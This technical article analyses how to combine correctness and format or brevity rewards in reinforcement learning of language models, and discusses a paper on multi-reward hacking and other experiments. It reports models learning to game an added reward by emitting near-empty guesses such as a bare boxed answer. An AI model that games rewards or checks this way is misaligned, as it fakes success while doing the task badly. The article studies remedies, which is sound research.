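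The theorem doesn't cover separate normalisation, because the advantage then depends on which reward a response earned as well as on the total. The paper's calculations for MO-GRPO, a version without GDPO's batch step, gave mixed results. With groups of eight and a success rate of 0.9, the shortcut still won from the tested starting point when compatibility was 0.1. Above a compatibility of about 0.18, the outcome depended on the starting mix of behaviors, and the shortcut could win even when real attempts were more common. Separate normalisation can therefore protect real attempts in some conditions, but one of those conditions is that the model already succeeds most of the time.

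### The remedy and its results

The paper's remedy, trust-anchored gating, makes the auxiliary reward conditional on the primary one. With one auxiliary reward, the combined reward is

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

where $R_P$ and $R_A$ are the primary and auxiliary rewards, each 0 or 1, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. At $\lambda = 1$, the setting in the main experiments, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct one 0.5, and a correct one that also earns the auxiliary reward 1. These are half the rewards behind the "format counts only if correct" column in the first table, so GRPO produces the same advantages from both. Within the paper's model, this rule leads to real attempts from any starting point, provided that they sometimes succeed.

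The experiments used two Qwen3 models, trained for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems with a limit of 512 tokens. In one set of experiments, responses shorter than 200 tokens received the auxiliary reward. The table gives the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts, followed by the average response length in tokens.

| Rule | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1%, 328 | 63.4%, 310 |
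| Equal-weight addition | 13.8%, 9 | 22.0%, 9 |
| Separate normalisation (MO-GRPO) | 15.1%, 9 | 21.7%, 9 |
| Credit only for correct and short together | 14.2%, 9 | 21.9%, 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 45.3%, 220 | 58.1%, 175 |

Adding the format reward at equal weight taught the models to guess. When asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, the smaller model wrote only "Answer:" and `\boxed{1}`, though the correct answer is 4. The comparison doesn't include GDPO, but GDPO probably wouldn't have prevented this collapse, because its batch step rescales every response's advantage by the same factor and wouldn't change which responses in a group earn the higher advantages.

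The same pattern appeared in programming, where the auxiliary reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. Adding the two rewards with equal weight reduced the 4B model's success rate from 59.3% to 35.0%, while the conditional rule kept it at 59.5%. Lowering the auxiliary weight helped in only one of the main mathematics tests. When the auxiliary reward went to negative answers, which are rarely correct, and was weighted at 0.1 against 0.9 for correctness, the 4B model stayed at 61.6% but the 1.7B model fell to 4.0%.

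The conditional rule removed the reward for short, wrong answers but didn't stop the model from writing them. In the smaller model, 39% of responses were short and wrong after training with the conditional rule, against about 7% after training on correctness alone. A model can't always predict whether its answer will be right, so behaviour rewarded on easy problems can spread to hard ones. Near-empty think tags that get full credit on easy problems could spread in the same way.

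### How far the results carry over to tags

None of these experiments uses tags, and the paper's model fits brevity much better than tags. The model assumes that a real attempt that fails never earns the auxiliary reward. That is reasonable for brevity, because working through a hard problem takes more than 200 tokens whether or not it succeeds. But think and answer tags add only a few tokens, and a wrong solution can include them as easily as a correct one.

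This difference removes the cause of the collapse. If real attempts include the tags as reliably as filler does, both earn the same format reward on average, and correctness decides which earns more overall. The earlier inequality for degenerate output implies an exception when filler passes the format check more often than real reasoning does. This can happen, for example, because long responses hit the token limit or because a base model reasons well only in its own layout. The format reward then acts partly like a brevity reward, and the paper's warning applies more directly.

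Tags don't always give an $\eta$ close to 1. In the paper, compatibility $\eta$ is the chance of earning both rewards, so it can't exceed the chance of solving the problem. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, $\eta$ is at most 0.05, however easy the tags are.

The theorem also describes the end point of training, which may take many updates to reach. In one calculation with $\eta = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the shortcut took about a million updates to reach a probability of 99%. Updates in this three-choice model don't correspond to a language model's training steps, but the example shows that a takeover that is certain in theory can be too slow to matter.

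Some of the paper's results suggest that compatibility matters. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with equal-weight addition and a brevity limit of 128 tokens, learned to reason within the limit instead of guessing. The paper reports accuracy of 55% to 62% for several such runs, including this one, compared with 76.6% for training on correctness alone. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 512-token limit scored 57.9%, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone. Both models lost accuracy, but far less than those that collapsed to nine-token answers. Tags usually interfere with reasoning even less than these limits do, so equal-weight addition is less risky for tags than the main results suggest.

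The paper's method for choosing the primary reward is poorly suited to format rewards. It trains the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and picks the reward that moves the model least from its starting point. This worked with rewards for brevity and negative answers, which pushed the models into behavior they had almost never shown before. But a model that already writes the tags would hardly change under a format reward, because nearly all its responses would earn the same score. The method could then choose format as the primary reward and make correctness conditional on it. A developer who knows that correctness matters more should designate it as the primary reward.

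### Format counts only when the answer is correct

Under this rule, a response that follows the format but contains no real reasoning gets no reward if its answer is wrong. It still gets both rewards if it guesses correctly, so the protection is weak on yes-or-no questions and strong on problems with many possible answers.

The closest evidence is again about length. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition mathematics with a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. One version rewarded all responses within the limit, and the other rewarded them only if they were also correct. The average covers five mathematics tests.

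| Method | When the length reward counts | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 68.0% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | Always | 68.3% | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Only if correct | 68.3% | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Always | 68.9% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Only if correct | 70.3% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GRPO, making the length reward conditional on correctness left average accuracy unchanged, since a gain on AIME offset small losses elsewhere. With GDPO, it raised average accuracy by 1.4 points. In both cases the model broke the length limit more often, especially on AIME, the hardest test, because wrong responses no longer earned a reward for being short and were more common on hard problems. By analogy, a conditional format reward would enforce tags least on the problems the model most often gets wrong. That may be acceptable if the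 tags only help a reader, but not if software has to parse every response.

In these experiments, reducing the weight of the length reward was a poor substitute for making the reward conditional. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often responses exceeded the limit, and only 0.25 made a clear difference. Once the reward was conditional, lowering its weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily relaxed the limit. Conditioning might also give developers fine control over a format reward, but these experiments did not test this.

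The main drawback of a conditional format reward for zero RL is that it gives no signal when all the answers are wrong. It often gives none when some are right, either. If a group has one correct response, that response gets an advantage of +2.65 with or without the tags, because GRPO's rescaling cancels the size of the gap when there are only two reward levels. The bonus changes the update only when some correct responses in the group follow the format and others don't.

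Such groups are rare early in training. Suppose a model solves 5% of its attempts and formats 20% of its responses, independently, and the extractor is lenient. With groups of eight, an added format reward can affect the update in 83% of groups, because they contain both formatted and unformatted responses. A conditional reward can affect it in only about 2%. Worse, most correct responses are unformatted at this stage, so the accuracy reward mostly reinforces responses without the tags. Once the model solves half its attempts and formats 80% of its responses, the conditional reward can affect the update in 56% of groups.

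The rule therefore suits a model that can solve a fair share of the problems but sometimes gets the format wrong. For a weaker model, a developer could start with a small added reward and make it conditional later, or teach the format by fine-tuning first. With a strict extractor, the condition often makes the format reward redundant, because an answer counts as correct only if it is in the right place. The bonus can then teach only the parts of the layout that the extractor doesn't need, such as the think tags.

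### Correctness counts only when the format is right

The opposite condition makes the structure mandatory by rewarding correctness only when the response follows the format. In the first table, a correct answer without the format gets −1.13, while a wrong answer with it gets +0.38 because the format reward still counts on its own. A developer can avoid favouring that wrong answer by rewarding only responses that are both correct and formatted. The only successful response in the group then gets +2.65, and all the others get −0.38. This extends a strict extractor's requirement from the answer's location to the whole layout.

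Either version discards correct answers that are badly formatted. If a model formats only 20% of its responses properly, training loses four fifths of the model's correct answers, which leaves a base model that solves few problems with too little to learn from. Strict formats caused the same loss of exploration in SimpleRL-Zoo.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* shows that a conditional reward can fail badly when the second condition conflicts with the task. When only answers that were both correct and short were rewarded, the model produced nine-token guesses, as the earlier table shows. Correct solutions longer than 200 tokens received no reward, so the model got the most reward from short guesses that were occasionally right. When only answers that were both correct and negative were rewarded, the 4B model solved 5.1% of problems, against 63.4% with correctness alone. Tags shouldn't cause such a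 severe conflict, but a very detailed layout might if the model rarely completes it while reasoning at length.

A developer can limit the condition to what the program needs. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic problems whose answers are true, false or unknown. The model has to argue for each answer in turn, in a separate section. The sections for "true" and "false" also have a place for a formal proof that Lean 4, a proof-checking program, can verify. The format check rejects a response if a required part is missing, repeated, out of order or unreadable.

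A rejected response, such as one that repeats a section, loses its format reward but keeps its reward for a correct final answer if the program can read that answer. Chen and colleagues add these two rewards with separate weights. They apply the stricter condition section by section, so an unreadable section earns nothing for its conclusion, its proof or its consistency with the final answer, while readable sections of the same response keep their rewards.

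In their experiment on Qwen3-8B, training with the answer and format rewards reached an average accuracy of 92.7% over six tests, while training with random rewards reached 91.9%. These results don't isolate the effect of this format rule, because the experiment has no run without the format reward and none in which a format failure cancels the answer reward.

*VeriLogic* shows that which tokens receive a reward can matter more than how the reward is scaled. Chen and colleagues standardised the rewards for each section separately and applied them only to the tokens in that section, which raised accuracy from 92.7% to 93.7%. Accuracy fell to 90.8% when they applied the same section rewards to every token, and to 72.8% when they swapped the rewards for the "true" and "false" sections.

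A developer could also apply the accuracy advantage to the whole response and the format advantage only to the tags, so that the format reward would no longer reinforce whatever text is between them. Chen and colleagues apply their format reward to every token, so they have not tested this version.
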